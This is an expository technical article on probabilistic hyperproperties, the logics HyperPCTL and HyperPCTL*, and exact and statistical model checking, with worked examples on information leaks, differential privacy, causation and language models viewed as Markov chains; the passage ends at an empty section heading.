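# Probabilistic hyperproperties and statistical model checking for systems that generate random sequences

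## Properties that compare several random runs of a system

A probabilistic hyperproperty is a requirement that compares several random runs of a system. One example is "Changing the secret password must not change the probability of any public output." Watching the system run with a single password, however many times, is not enough to check this. Many of the early examples came from computer security. Requirements of the same form appear in fairness (two applicants who differ only in sex should have the same chance of a loan) and in the behaviour of language models (the same question in two wordings should draw "yes" equally often). The subject grew out of probabilistic model checking, an automated way of verifying quantitative claims about systems that behave at random. In *Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker date that method's basic theory to the 1980s and mention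 uses from airbag controllers to cardiac pacemakers.

### Runs, Markov chains and PCTL

A run (also called a trace or path) is the sequence of states a system passes through in one execution. A Markov chain is a system that moves between states at random in discrete steps, with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

A device that sends a message can be modelled as a chain with three states, *try*, *fail* and *succ*. This is a simplified version of a teaching example from PRISM, a widely used model checker. From *try*, the chain moves to *succ* with probability 0.98, to *fail* with probability 0.01, and stays in *try* with probability 0.01. The other two states are final, and once the chain enters one of them, it repeats that state forever. This convention makes every run infinitely long, so finished runs don't need separate treatment.

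Each state has labels, which are basic facts that are true or false in that state. Logicians call them atomic propositions. Here each state has one label, its own name. In a larger model, many states may share a label such as "hazard", and one state may have several labels.

The probability that a run begins with a given sequence of steps is the product of the probabilities of those steps. Starting from *try*, the chance of one retry followed by success is 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0098. The chance that the message ever gets through is the sum over every possible number of retries, 0.98 + 0.0098 + 0.000098 + … = 98/99, or about 0.99.

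"Ever gets through" is a temporal statement about a run, and four operators are enough for most statements of this kind.

| Operator | It holds on a run when | Example | Probability from *try* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X a ("next") | a is true in the state after the first | X succ | 0.98 |
| a U b ("until") | b is true at some point, and a at every point before it | try U succ | 98/99 |
| F a ("eventually") | a is true at some point | F fail | 1/99 |
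| G a ("always") | a is true at every point | G ¬fail | 98/99 |

In the last row, a run that retries forever satisfies G ¬fail because it never fails, although it never succeeds either. Such a run has probability zero, so "never fails" and "eventually succeeds" have the same probability.

PCTL, short for probabilistic computation tree logic, puts a bound on such a probability. The formula P≥0.95 [F succ] is true in a state if runs from that state eventually succeed with probability at least 0.95. It is true in *try* and *succ*, and false in *fail*. Because the formula is either true or false in each state, it can be used inside another formula. For example, P≥0.9 [X P≥1 [F succ]] is true in a state if, with probability at least 0.9, the next state is one from which runs eventually succeed with probability 1. It is true in *try*, where the probability of moving to such a state is 0.98. Model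 checkers also accept the query P=? [F succ] and return the probability.

Each probability bound in PCTL compares one probability with a fixed constant, so PCTL cannot express the requirement that two starting states have the same chance of success, whatever that chance is. On a small model, an engineer could compute both probabilities and compare them by hand. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour (2018) designed HyperPCTL because PCTL and its relatives refer to only one run at a time.

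### Requirements that single runs cannot settle

The standard example from security, noninterference, does not involve probabilities. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2023) traces it to a 1982 paper by Goguen and Meseguer. In a system where "high" users handle secrets and "low" users see only public outputs, noninterference requires that the low users observe exactly what they would have observed if the high users had done nothing.

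No list of permitted runs can separate programs that leak a secret from programs that don't, if a program is accepted whenever all its runs are on the list. For example, a program that copies a secret bit h to a public output l has two runs, one where both bits are 0 and one where both are 1. A program that always prints 0 also produces the first run, and a program that always prints 1 also produces the second. These two constant programs leak nothing, so the list has to include all their runs. It then includes both runs of the copying program, which is accepted even though it leaks h.

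Clarkson and Schneider (2009) turned this observation into a definition in *Hyperproperties*. They model a system as the set T of its possible runs. An ordinary requirement, such as "never write to the network after reading a file", is what they call a trace property. It is a set P of permitted runs, and the system meets it if every run in T belongs to P. A hyperproperty H is a set of permitted *sets* of runs, and the system meets it if T itself is one of those sets. Any requirement on a set of runs can therefore be expressed as a hyperproperty.

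Engineers often start from a loose specification and narrow it step by step, removing possible behaviours as they go. Removing runs can break a hyperproperty, although it can never break a trace property. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that may output 0, 1 or the secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. Narrowing the system so that it always outputs the secret bit adds no new behaviour, but the output now depends on the secret.

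Taken literally, the definition also covers P≥0.95 [F succ]. One failed message does not violate this bound, just as one slow response does not violate a limit on the mean response time over all runs. Clarkson and Schneider count such a limit as a hyperproperty. Still, each run counts toward the probability of success separately, as a success or a failure. Noninterference is more demanding because it compares runs with each other.

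HyperLTL is a logic for writing down this kind of matching. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, built it from LTL, linear temporal logic, which applies the four operators above to one run at a time, without probabilities. HyperLTL adds names for runs and two quantifiers: ∀π, "for all runs π", and ∃π, "there exists a run π". Each label then carries the name of the run it belongs to. In Finkbeiner's notation, with l for a public input and o for a public output (each a single bit), the requirement called observational determinism is

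∀π. ∀π′. (l_π ↔ l_π′) → G (o_π ↔ o_π′)

Under this formula, any two runs that start with the same public input must have the same public outputs at every step. The operator G advances both runs together, so step five of one run is compared with step five of the other. The secret input does not appear in the formula, so the outputs must agree even if the two runs have different secret inputs.

Mixing the quantifiers gives a more lenient requirement, generalized noninterference. For all runs π and π′, there exists a run π″ that has the secret inputs of π and the public inputs and outputs of π′. Whatever a low user has seen could therefore also have happened with any other secret that the system admits. Systems whose outputs vary can meet this requirement, but it is harder to check. Finkbeiner notes that formulas with only "for all" can be checked efficiently in the size of the model, while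 each switch between "for all" and "there exists" can add another exponential to the complexity.

### Why "all pairs of runs agree" is too strict

Observational determinism is unsuitable for a system that is meant to behave randomly. A program that ignores the secret and tosses a fair coin leaks nothing, yet it violates the formula as soon as two tosses differ. Generalized noninterference, the obvious alternative, has the opposite flaw, because it accepts some programs that do leak.

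A program from Clarkson and colleagues' paper shows both problems. It copies the secret bit h to l, sets l to 0, or sets l to 1. The paper doesn't specify how the program chooses among these three branches. Suppose it chooses at random, with fixed probabilities.

| Weights on copy, 0 and 1 | Probability that l = 1 if h = 0 | Probability that l = 1 if h = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
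| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With the weights in the top row, the output l is a coin toss, independent of the secret h. With those in the bottom row, an observer who began with no idea about h and sees l = 1 can be 99% sure that h is 1. Yet all four combinations of h and l are possible in every row, so observational determinism fails in all three rows and generalized noninterference holds in all three. No other HyperLTL formula can distinguish the three versions either, because the truth of a HyperLTL formula depends only on which runs are possible, and the three versions have the same possible runs.

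The rows differ in how often each output occurs. The requirement has to be that each public output, such as l = 1, has the same probability for h = 0 as for h = 1. In practice, a specification usually allows a tolerance ε, the largest accepted difference between the two probabilities. With ε = 0.05, the program in the top row passes and the others fail.

This takes more than a set of runs, because a set does not record how often each run occurs. Clarkson and Schneider include the transition probabilities in the states, which makes probabilistic noninterference a hyperproperty. Their approach defines such requirements but does not provide a language for writing them. The HyperLTL paper left policies with probabilities to future work, and HyperPCTL, a logic for such policies, followed four years later. The table also assumes that the weights are known and fixed. If an attacker can influence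 which branch the program takes, there is no single probability to compare, and the requirement must cover every possible rule for choosing the branch.

### A language model as a Markov chain

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software around it draws one, appends it, and repeats. In a Markov chain, the next step depends only on the current state. Text generation meets this definition if the state is the entire text so far, even when the next word depends on something forty pages back. A transition appends a token, the prompt is the starting state, and a run is a completion.

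Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, described any language model with a finite vocabulary and a finite context window, the longest text it can take as input, as a Markov chain. If the vocabulary has T tokens and the window holds K, the states are the roughly T^K sequences of up to K tokens. When the window is full, each new token pushes out the oldest one. They trained a toy model on 0s and 1s with a window of three, which gives 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, and recovered its complete transition matrix by prompting it with every possible sequence. They estimated that GPT-3's transition matrix has about 10^9632 nonzero entries.

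As long as the text fits in the window, it only grows, so no run visits the same state twice and the chain is a tree with the prompt at its root. This makes the mathematics simpler than for the message sender, which can loop. The tree is still very large, since a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 10^47 different continuations of ten tokens.

Atomic propositions on such a chain are facts about the text, such as "the answer is yes". *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) lets the user supply a function that assigns a whole number to each string, for example a count of male and female terms. The user can then write a PCTL query to find the probability that the model produces a biased text within a given number of tokens. To keep the chain manageable, the method follows only the most likely tokens at each step and sends the remaining probability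 to a single final state.

These questions still concern one random run from one prompt. Comparative properties have the same form as noninterference, with prompts as the inputs. For example, a specification can require that the probability of "yes" differ by at most ε between two loan applications that are identical except for the applicant's name. The public output here is the final answer, not the whole text. The part of a run that a specification concerns is called its observable, and the choice of observable matters because two completions that give the same answer will rarely match word for word. Observational determinism over the full text would require the model to produce identical text whenever it gets the same prompt, which a model that samples its tokens will normally fail to do within a few attempts.

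### Exact and statistical model checking

Exact model checking works on the complete model. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026), a tutorial for the open-source model checker Storm, describes the classical routine, in which the user specifies the system precisely and the tool builds the explicit Markov model and computes the answer from it. For the message sender, the computation is one equation. If x is the probability of eventual success from *try*, then x = 0.98 + 0.01x, so x = 98/99. Larger models give larger systems of equations. Statistical model checking does not use the matrix. It runs the system many times, counts how often the formula holds, and decides from the count. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) notes that this requires only the ability to execute the system, so it also works on black boxes and on systems with infinitely many states.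 However, the verdict can be wrong. A sound method keeps the chance of error below a limit chosen beforehand, but a tighter limit requires more runs, and the method has difficulty when the true probability is very close to the threshold. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) found that many existing tools give wrong results more often than their stated error limits allow. Building the full matrix for a language model is infeasible, so the options are to sample runs or to check a truncated chain exactly.

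## HyperPCTL and exact checking on Markov chains

Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour built HyperPCTL by adding arithmetic on probabilities and variables that stand for states to PCTL's temporal operators. A formula can therefore compare the probability of an event from one starting state with the probability of an event from another.

### State variables and probability expressions

In HyperPCTL, the quantifiers ∀σ ("for all states σ") and ∃σ ("there exists a state σ") range over the states of a Markov chain. HyperLTL quantifies over runs instead, which suits a system without probabilities. In a random system, a single infinite run usually has probability zero, but a state determines the probability of every event on the runs that start there. Each proposition is labelled with its state variable, so succ_σ refers to the run that starts in σ.

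A probability expression is P(φ) for a temporal condition φ, a rational constant, or a sum, difference or product of such expressions. A formula compares two expressions with <, ≤, =, ≥ or >, and can join comparisons with "and", "not" and the quantifiers. The temporal conditions are X and U, from which F and G follow, and a version of U with a time window. For the message sender, the old PCTL bound becomes

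∀σ. try_σ ⇒ P(F succ_σ) ≥ 0.95

The next formula has no counterpart in PCTL:

∀σ. ∀σ′. (init_σ ∧ init_σ′) ⇒ P(F a_σ) = P(F a_σ′)

The formula is true if all states labelled init have the same probability of eventually reaching a state labelled a. Without the condition on init, the formula would also compare intermediate and final states. To allow a tolerance ε, the equation becomes P(F a_σ) − P(F a_σ′) ≤ ε. One inequality is enough because the quantifiers cover every pair of states in both orders.

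Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour illustrate the formula on a chain of seven states. Two are initial (s0 and s1), one is intermediate (called m here), and four are final.

| From | To a final state with label a | To m | To a final state without a |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| s1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| m | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

From s0, the probability of reaching a is 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44. From s1 it is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, so the formula is true. Replacing F with X makes it false, because the probability of being in a after one step is 0.4 from s0 and 0.3 from s1. An observer can therefore learn something about the starting state from when a is reached, but not from whether it is reached.

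### Self-composition

Some formulas mention two runs inside the same P(…), such as P(X (a_σ ∧ a_σ′)), the probability that both runs are in a after one step. To give these a meaning, Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour use self-composition, which treats several copies of the chain as one larger chain. With n copies, a state of the larger chain is a tuple (s₁, …, sₙ), and all copies move at once. The copies run independently, so their transition probabilities multiply:

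Pⁿ((s₁, …, sₙ), (s₁′, …, sₙ′)) = P(s₁, s₁′) × … × P(sₙ, sₙ′)

Each label carries the number of its copy as a subscript, so a₂ means that the second copy is in a state labeled a. In the example, the probability that the pair (s0, s1) moves to a pair labeled both a₁ and a₂ is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

P(G (a_σ ↔ a_σ′)), the probability that the two runs agree about a at every step, sums over three cases. Both runs can reach a in the first step (0.12). Both can go to m (0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14) and then agree with probability 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68. Or the run from s0 can end without a while the other goes to m (0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28) and then also misses a (0.8). The total is 0.12 + 0.14 × 0.68 + 0.28 × 0.8 = 0.4392, so the two runs disagree at some step more often than not, even though they are equally likely to reach a. Starting both runs in s0 raises the probability of agreement only to 0.4752, because they still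 make their random moves independently.

A formula like P(F a_σ) = P(F a_σ′) does not need the composed chain, because each probability involves only one run. Once all choices in the system are fixed, such probabilities can be computed separately on the original model, whereas requirements that match runs step by step need self-composition. Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2026) base their faster algorithms on this distinction in *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs*.

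### A race that leaks a secret

Probabilistic noninterference is the requirement that initial states with the same public inputs give every public observation the same probability, whatever the secrets are. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour test it on a classic program with two threads, which share a secret number h and a public variable l:

- Thread A: while h > 0, subtract 1 from h; then set l to 2.
- Thread B: set l to 1.

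The leak comes from timing, since neither thread copies h into l. The later assignment overwrites the earlier one, so l ends as 1 only if B runs after A has finished. Thread A takes 2h + 2 steps: h + 1 tests of whether h > 0, h subtractions and one assignment. If the system picks an unfinished thread with equal probability at each step, it must pick A 2h + 2 times in a row for l to end as 1, which has probability 2^−(2h+2).

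| Secret h | Steps of thread A | Probability that l ends as 1 | Probability that l ends as 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/16 | 15/16 |
| 5 | 12 | 1/4096 | 4095/4096 |

With fin as a label for states in which both threads have finished, the noninterference formula for this program is

∀σ. ∀σ′. (init_σ ∧ init_σ′ ∧ h_σ ≠ h_σ′) ⇒
[ P(F (fin_σ ∧ (l=1)_σ)) = P(F (fin_σ′ ∧ (l=1)_σ′)) ∧ P(F (fin_σ ∧ (l=2)_σ)) = P(F (fin_σ′ ∧ (l=2)_σ′)) ]

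The formula is false, because 1/4 ≠ 1/4096. The label fin is easy to forget, and Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour left it out in a preprint. For every h, both assignments eventually happen, so l is 1 at some point with probability 1 and 2 at some point with probability 1. Without fin, the formula would compare 1 with 1 and hold for a program that leaks.

Changing the probabilities repairs the program only if one thread always waits for the other. If the system picks B with probability q while both threads are unfinished, l ends as 1 with probability (1 − q)^(2h+2), which is the same for all h only if q is 0 or 1. *Parameter Synthesis for Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues, 2020) automates this kind of search for a fragment of HyperPCTL. Given a chain with unknown transition probabilities, its method computes regions of values that satisfy a formula and regions that violate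 it. If an attacker can choose the order of the threads, the system is an MDP rather than a Markov chain. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues, 2020) extends HyperPCTL to MDPs.

The formula protects only secrets that are already present at the start. Carelli and Finkbeiner (2026) point out in *Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties* that this is weaker than Gray's original definition, which concerns systems that keep receiving secret inputs. For example, a program could ignore its initial secret, then receive a new random secret bit at every step and print it one step later. Its output looks like a series of fair coin tosses from every initial state, so the program satisfies the formula even though it reveals every bit it receives.

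Gray's definition rules this out by requiring that the conditional probability of the next output, given everything public so far, stay the same when the past secrets are also known. For the program above, that probability is 1/2 without the secrets and 0 or 1 with them. HyperPCTL cannot condition on a whole history, so Carelli and Finkbeiner designed a logic that can. Checking an arbitrary formula of their logic is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it for every chain. But they identify a fragment that includes Gray's requirement and can be checked in time polynomial in the size of the chain.

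### Bisimulation, privacy and causation

One way to prove noninterference is to show that states which differ only in their secrets behave alike at every step. Such a relation between states is a probabilistic bisimulation. It divides the states into classes so that two states in the same class have the same labels and the same probability of moving to each class. Suppose someone proposes classes B1, …, Bk and adds the name of its class to each state as a label. HyperPCTL can then check the proposal:

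∀σ. ∀σ′. ⋀ᵢ [ (Bi_σ ∧ Bi_σ′) ⇒ ( ⋀ₐ (a_σ ↔ a_σ′) ∧ ⋀ⱼ P(X Bj_σ) = P(X Bj_σ′) ) ]

Here ⋀ means "and", repeated over all classes or all the original labels. Bisimilar states satisfy the same PCTL formulas. In the seven-state chain, s0 and s1 cannot share a class, because s0 moves to states labelled a with probability 0.4 and s1 does so with probability 0.3. Bisimulation is therefore stricter than requiring equal chances of eventual success. It is also too strict to be a general test for leaks, because two states may behave differently only because their public histories differ.

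Differential privacy limits the ratio of two probabilities. A randomized procedure that answers queries about a database is differentially private with parameter κ (usually written ε in the privacy literature) if changing one person's record multiplies the probability of any set S of answers by at most e^κ. In HyperPCTL this is

∀σ. ∀σ′. similar(σ, σ′) ⇒ P(F (out ∈ S)_σ) ≤ e^κ · P(F (out ∈ S)_σ′)

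where "similar" means that the two databases differ in one record. HyperPCTL has no division, but multiplying out the ratio avoids the need for it. The grammar allows only rational constants, so e^κ has to be rational or rounded to a rational number.

Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour apply the formula to randomized response, a survey method for embarrassing questions. Each participant tosses a fair coin and answers truthfully on tails. On heads, the participant tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is "yes" says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and someone whose true answer is "no" says it with probability 1/4. The two probabilities are swapped for the answer "no", so their ratio never exceeds 3 and the survey is private with κ = ln 3. Noninterference would require the probabilities to be equal, but then the answers would carry no information about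 the participants.

Ratios and differences can rank systems in opposite ways. The survey's two probabilities differ by 0.5, far more than most tolerances would allow. In the thread race, the chance that l ends as 1 differs by only 0.0002 between h = 5 and h = 6, but the ratio is 4. Seeing that rare outcome therefore reveals more about which of the two secrets is present than a survey answer reveals about a participant. For rare outcomes, a check that bounds the difference by a small ε can accept a program that a bound on the ratio would reject. Leakage measures address a separate question, how much a program reveals on average.

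The last example, probabilistic causation, is the idea that a cause makes its effect more likely, as smoking does for lung cancer, even though some smokers never fall ill. For a cause c and an effect e, a formula for it is

∀σ. ∀σ′. (c_σ ∧ init_σ′) ⇒ P(F e_σ) > P(¬c_σ′ U e_σ′)

The probability of reaching e from a state where c is true must exceed the probability of reaching e from an initial state without c occurring first. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour's published formula has "and" in place of the implication and omits init. In that form, the formula is false on every chain that has a state without c.

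Even after this correction, the formula can be true when c does not cause e. Suppose half of all runs pass through c, half do not, and 30% of each half reach e. Then c makes no difference to e, but the formula is true because the left-hand side is 0.3 and the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The right-hand side is smaller only because it excludes the half of runs that pass through c. Multiplying the left-hand side by P(G ¬c_σ′), the probability that c never happens, makes both sides 0.15 and fixes this example.

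Correlation without causation is another source of error. A falling barometer, for example, precedes storms without causing them, since a drop in air pressure causes both. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour discuss this problem themselves and add a condition meant to reject c as a cause of e if some further event screens it off, meaning that once this event has happened, c makes no difference to the probability of e.

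### The checking algorithm

The algorithm takes a finite chain and a formula with n quantifiers. It proceeds from the innermost parts of the formula outwards:

1. Number the state variables σ₁, …, σₙ and build the composed chain of all n-tuples of states.
2. Mark each tuple with the propositions that are true in it, and then with the combinations by "and" and "not".
3. For each P(…), compute a probability for every tuple. With X, this is the sum of the transition probabilities to tuples where the condition is true. With U, it is the solution of a system of linear equations.
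4. Carry out the arithmetic, and mark the tuples in which the comparison is true.
5. Resolve the quantifiers. A tuple satisfies ∃σᵢ if some replacement of its i-th entry gives a marked tuple, and ∀σᵢ if every replacement does. When all quantifiers are resolved, either every tuple has the mark or none does, and this is the answer.

For P(a U b), the equations have one unknown per tuple. The unknown is 1 if b is true in the tuple. It is 0 if neither a nor b is true there, or if no tuple where b is true can be reached from it. Otherwise, it is the average of the unknowns of the next tuples, weighted by the transition probabilities.

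The race is a small test case, with 27 states if h is at most 5. Thread A has twelve positions before it finishes, each with B finished or not, which gives 24 states. In one more state, A has finished and B is still waiting, and the two final states have l = 1 and l = 2. Let x_k be the probability that l ends as 1 when A has k steps left and B has not moved. Then x_0 = 1, because only B remains. For larger k, x_k = ½ · x_{k−1} + ½ · 0, where the second term is 0 because A will overwrite B's value if B moves before A finishes. So x_k = 2^−k, and k = 2h + 2 at the start.

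The formula has two quantifiers, so the algorithm solves these equations on 27² = 729 pairs of states. Each solution appears 27 times because the second program does not affect the first. The algorithm then compares the results for the 30 ordered pairs of initial states with different secrets, and the formula fails on all of them.

For conditions with a time window, the pseudocode in Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour's preprint adds up the probabilities of satisfying b at each step of the window, so a run that satisfies b at two steps is counted twice. For example, from a final state labeled a, the computed probability of being in a state labeled a within one step is 2. An implementation should count only the first time a run satisfies b.

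### What the quantifiers cost

Each of the n entries in a tuple can be any of the |S| states, so the composed chain has |S|ⁿ states. For a chain of 1,000 states, two quantifiers give a million pairs and three give a billion triples. The number of transitions grows the same way. If each state has five successors, each pair has 25 and each triple has 125.

For a fixed formula, n is constant, so |S|ⁿ is a polynomial and the running time is polynomial in the size of the chain, but it is exponential in the number of quantifiers. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard, so some such difficulty is hard to avoid. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and the known algorithms for the hardest of those take exponential time.

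The proof needs only a chain with two states, each looping to itself forever, and a label x on one of them. Choosing a state for σᵢ is then the same as choosing "true" or "false" for a logical variable xᵢ. Deciding whether logical formulas of the form "for all x₁ there exists x₂ such that …" are true is a standard PSPACE-hard problem, and any such formula can be turned into a HyperPCTL formula with the same quantifiers. The chain has no randomness, so the hardness comes from the quantifiers.

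Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour left open whether an algorithm could solve the problem using polynomial memory. Gerlach, Löding and Ábrahám (2025), in *A Hyperlogic for Strategies in Stochastic Games (Extended Version)*, proved similar bounds for a broader logic that compares players' strategies in stochastic games. When each strategy fixes one action per state, checking is PSPACE-hard and takes at most exponential time. It remains PSPACE-hard even if the number of state quantifiers is fixed. On a Markov chain, which has no choices of action, checking takes polynomial time once that number is fixed.

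Even polynomial-time algorithms can be too slow in practice, and *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2019) cites the time and memory that exact algorithms need as a reason to sample runs instead.

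## Logics that quantify over randomly drawn runs

A HyperPCTL formula quantifies over starting states, and each probability in it is taken over the runs from those states. This works well for a secret that is present at the start, but less well when the system has a single starting state and draws the secret later, or when a requirement describes a run in several stages. Wang, Nalluri, Bonakdarpour and Pajic designed HyperPCTL* for such cases in *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties*. The variables in HyperPCTL* stand for random runs.

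### HyperPCTL*

In HyperPCTL*, P^π(F succ_π) is the probability that a run π, drawn at random, starting from the initial state, eventually reaches success. For the message sender, this probability is 98/99. One operator can also draw several runs, as in P^(π₁,π₂)(φ), the probability that φ is true of two runs drawn independently. The logic has no "for all" or "there exists", so a probability operator has to introduce every run.

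The grammar has two kinds of expression. Formulas are true or false, and they consist of

- labels such as a_π, which refer to the current state of run π
- "not", "and", X, and U with or without a time limit
- comparisons between two numbers
- φ^π, which evaluates φ from the current state of π.

A numeric term is a probability P^π(φ), a constant, or an elementary function of other numeric terms. These functions include division and logarithms, which HyperPCTL lacks, so formulas can express conditional probabilities and entropies.

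This logic allows temporal operators to be nested freely inside a probability, whereas HyperPCTL allows only one per probability. One of the paper's examples is a processor cache that overwrites a random entry when it is full, which resists some attacks but may be slow. The example requires that after N steps, when the cache is nearly full, T hits in a row be more likely, by a margin ε, than T accesses with exactly one miss. Expressing this takes nested operators because each probability is for a pattern of T steps that begins after the first N.

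Another use is pair agreement, the probability that two independently drawn runs have the same observable. If the observable is whether a run ever reaches a, pair agreement is

P^(π₁,π₂)(F a_π₁ ↔ F a_π₂)

In the seven-state chain, a run from s0 reaches a with probability 0.44, so two independently drawn runs agree on whether they reach a with probability 0.44² + 0.56² = 0.5072. They agree about a at every step with probability 0.4752. The difference, 0.032, comes from pairs in which both runs reach a, but at different steps.

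### Drawing two runs together or one after the other

Suppose a program finishes after one step with probability 0.6 and after two steps with probability 0.4. Let φ be ¬done_π₂ U done_π₁, meaning that run π₂ does not finish before run π₁.

| Expression | Value |
| --- | --- |
| P^(π₁,π₂)(φ) | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76 |
| P^π₁(P^π₂(φ) > 0.9) | 0.6 |
| P^π₂(P^π₁(φ) > 0.9) | 0.4 |

The top row draws both runs together. In the middle row, the outer operator draws π₁ and holds it fixed while the inner operator varies π₂. If π₁ takes one step, φ is certain. If it takes two, φ has probability 0.4, which is below the inner threshold. The inner condition is therefore true for 60% of the runs π₁. In the bottom row, the outer operator fixes π₂ instead. If π₂ takes one step, φ has probability 0.6, which is also below the inner threshold. If it takes two, φ is certain, so the inner condition is true for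 40% of the runs π₂. If a specification requires the outer probability to exceed 0.5, the program satisfies it only with the order in the middle row.

The order matters because of the inner threshold. Without it, averaging the inner probability over the outer run gives 0.76 in either order.

An inner operator can also start its runs partway through an outer run, which is the purpose of φ^π. For example,

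P^π₁(X (P^π₂(F succ_π₂) ≥ 1)^π₁) ≥ 0.9

requires that, with probability at least 0.9, π₁ moves to a state from which fresh runs eventually succeed with probability 1. This is the nested PCTL formula P≥0.9 [X P≥1 [F succ]] with its runs named.

### Expressive power

PCTL* extends PCTL by allowing any combination of temporal operators inside a probability bound. Naming the runs, as in the last example, turns every PCTL* formula into a HyperPCTL* formula with the same meaning, so HyperPCTL* is at least as expressive as PCTL*.

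*Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* argues that its logic is strictly more expressive than PCTL*, using a chain with three equally likely outcomes and a formula stating that the ratio of two probabilities is 1/2. Any single probability on this chain is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so no single PCTL* probability can equal the ratio. This argument has a gap because a PCTL* formula may combine several bounds. On this chain, such a formula could require one probability to be 1/3 and the other to be 2/3.

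The claim is still correct, and a different chain proves it. Suppose the initial state moves to a final state labelled a with probability x, to one labelled b with probability y, and otherwise to one with no label. Then P^π₁(F a_π₁) = P^π₂(F b_π₂) is true exactly when x = y. A PCTL* formula can only compare x, y and sums such as x + y with finitely many constants. Choose x = y so that none of these quantities equals one of its constants. A small enough increase in y then changes none of the comparisons, so the PCTL* formula keeps its truth value while the equation becomes false.

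The paper also states a theorem that HyperPCTL* strictly subsumes HyperPCTL, although the preceding sentence calls the two logics incomparable. HyperPCTL* can nest one "until" inside another under a single probability, which HyperPCTL cannot. To translate HyperPCTL into HyperPCTL*, the proof has to replace the state quantifiers. It adds a new initial state that moves to each of the |S| states with probability 1/|S|, then lists the states one by one in the formula.

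The published example of this translation uses the wrong threshold, p/|S|, to express that two runs from some state s satisfy a condition with probability above p. The runs are independent, so both move to s with probability 1/|S|², and the threshold should be p/|S|². With ten states and p = 0.5, the published threshold is 0.05, but the probability it is compared with can never exceed 0.01. Even with the correct threshold, the translation turns one HyperPCTL formula into a different HyperPCTL* formula for each chain.

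There is no such theorem for HyperLTL. HyperPCTL* can express the probability that the part of a HyperLTL formula after the quantifiers holds, but "with probability 1" is weaker than "for all runs". The message sender reaches *succ* or *fail* with probability 1, yet ∀π. F (succ_π ∨ fail_π) is false because one possible run retries forever. "There exists" also differs from "with positive probability". For any run there exists a run that matches it at every step, namely itself, but if a program tosses a fair coin forever, a freshly drawn run matches a given one with probability 0.

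No published logic appears to be called "Probabilistic HyperLTL", though the name fairly describes this idea. Finkbeiner lists three probabilistic extensions: HyperPCTL, HyperPCTL* and PHL, a logic for MDPs that adds quantifiers over schedulers. In *Lightweight Verification of Hyperproperties*, Dobe, Schupp and colleagues attach a probability threshold to HyperLTL formulas without quantifiers and still call the logic HyperLTL. Graepler, Monmege and Talbot give HyperLTL formulas values between 0 and 1, but these values measure how well or how soon a system meets a requirement and are not probabilities.

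### Conditions inside a probability

Runs in HyperPCTL* normally begin in one initial state, so its noninterference formula is written for a program that draws the secret in the first step. Let H₀ and H₁ be the events that the secret is 0 and 1, respectively, and let φ be the event that the program ends with a particular public output. The formula requires P(H₀ ⇒ φ) and P(H₁ ⇒ φ) to differ by at most ε.

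These are not the conditional probabilities P(φ | H₀) and P(φ | H₁). An implication is true whenever its condition is false, so every run with the other secret counts as a success:

P(H ⇒ φ) = 1 − P(H) · (1 − P(φ | H))

If both secrets have probability P(H), the probabilities of the two implications differ by P(H) times the difference between the conditional probabilities. To allow a conditional difference of ε, the formula therefore needs a tolerance of ε · P(H). Without this correction, a formula with a tolerance of 0.05 holds for every program that has 20 or more equally likely secrets.

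If the secrets have different probabilities, no rescaling of the tolerance is enough.

| P(H₀), P(H₁) | P(φ given H₀), P(φ given H₁) | P(H₀ ⇒ φ), P(H₁ ⇒ φ) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.0002 | 0.625, 0.5001 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.95, 0.55 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.91, 0.91 |

The top row shows the thread race with h = 0 and h = 5 as equally likely secrets, where the gap shrinks from about 0.25 to 0.125. In the middle row, nothing leaks, but the implications differ by 0.4. In the bottom row, the implications are equal even though the output reveals a great deal about the secret.

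Writing the conditional probability as the ratio P^π₁(H_π₁ ∧ φ_π₁) / P^π₂(H_π₂) avoids the problem, and the grammar allows this as long as H has positive probability. The paper uses such ratios in its formula for probabilistic causation, which requires P(c ∧ e) / P(c) > P(¬c ∧ e) / P(¬c). In the earlier example, where half of all runs pass through c and 30% of each half reach e, both sides are 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3, so the formula correctly does not count c as a cause.

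### Real-valued signals

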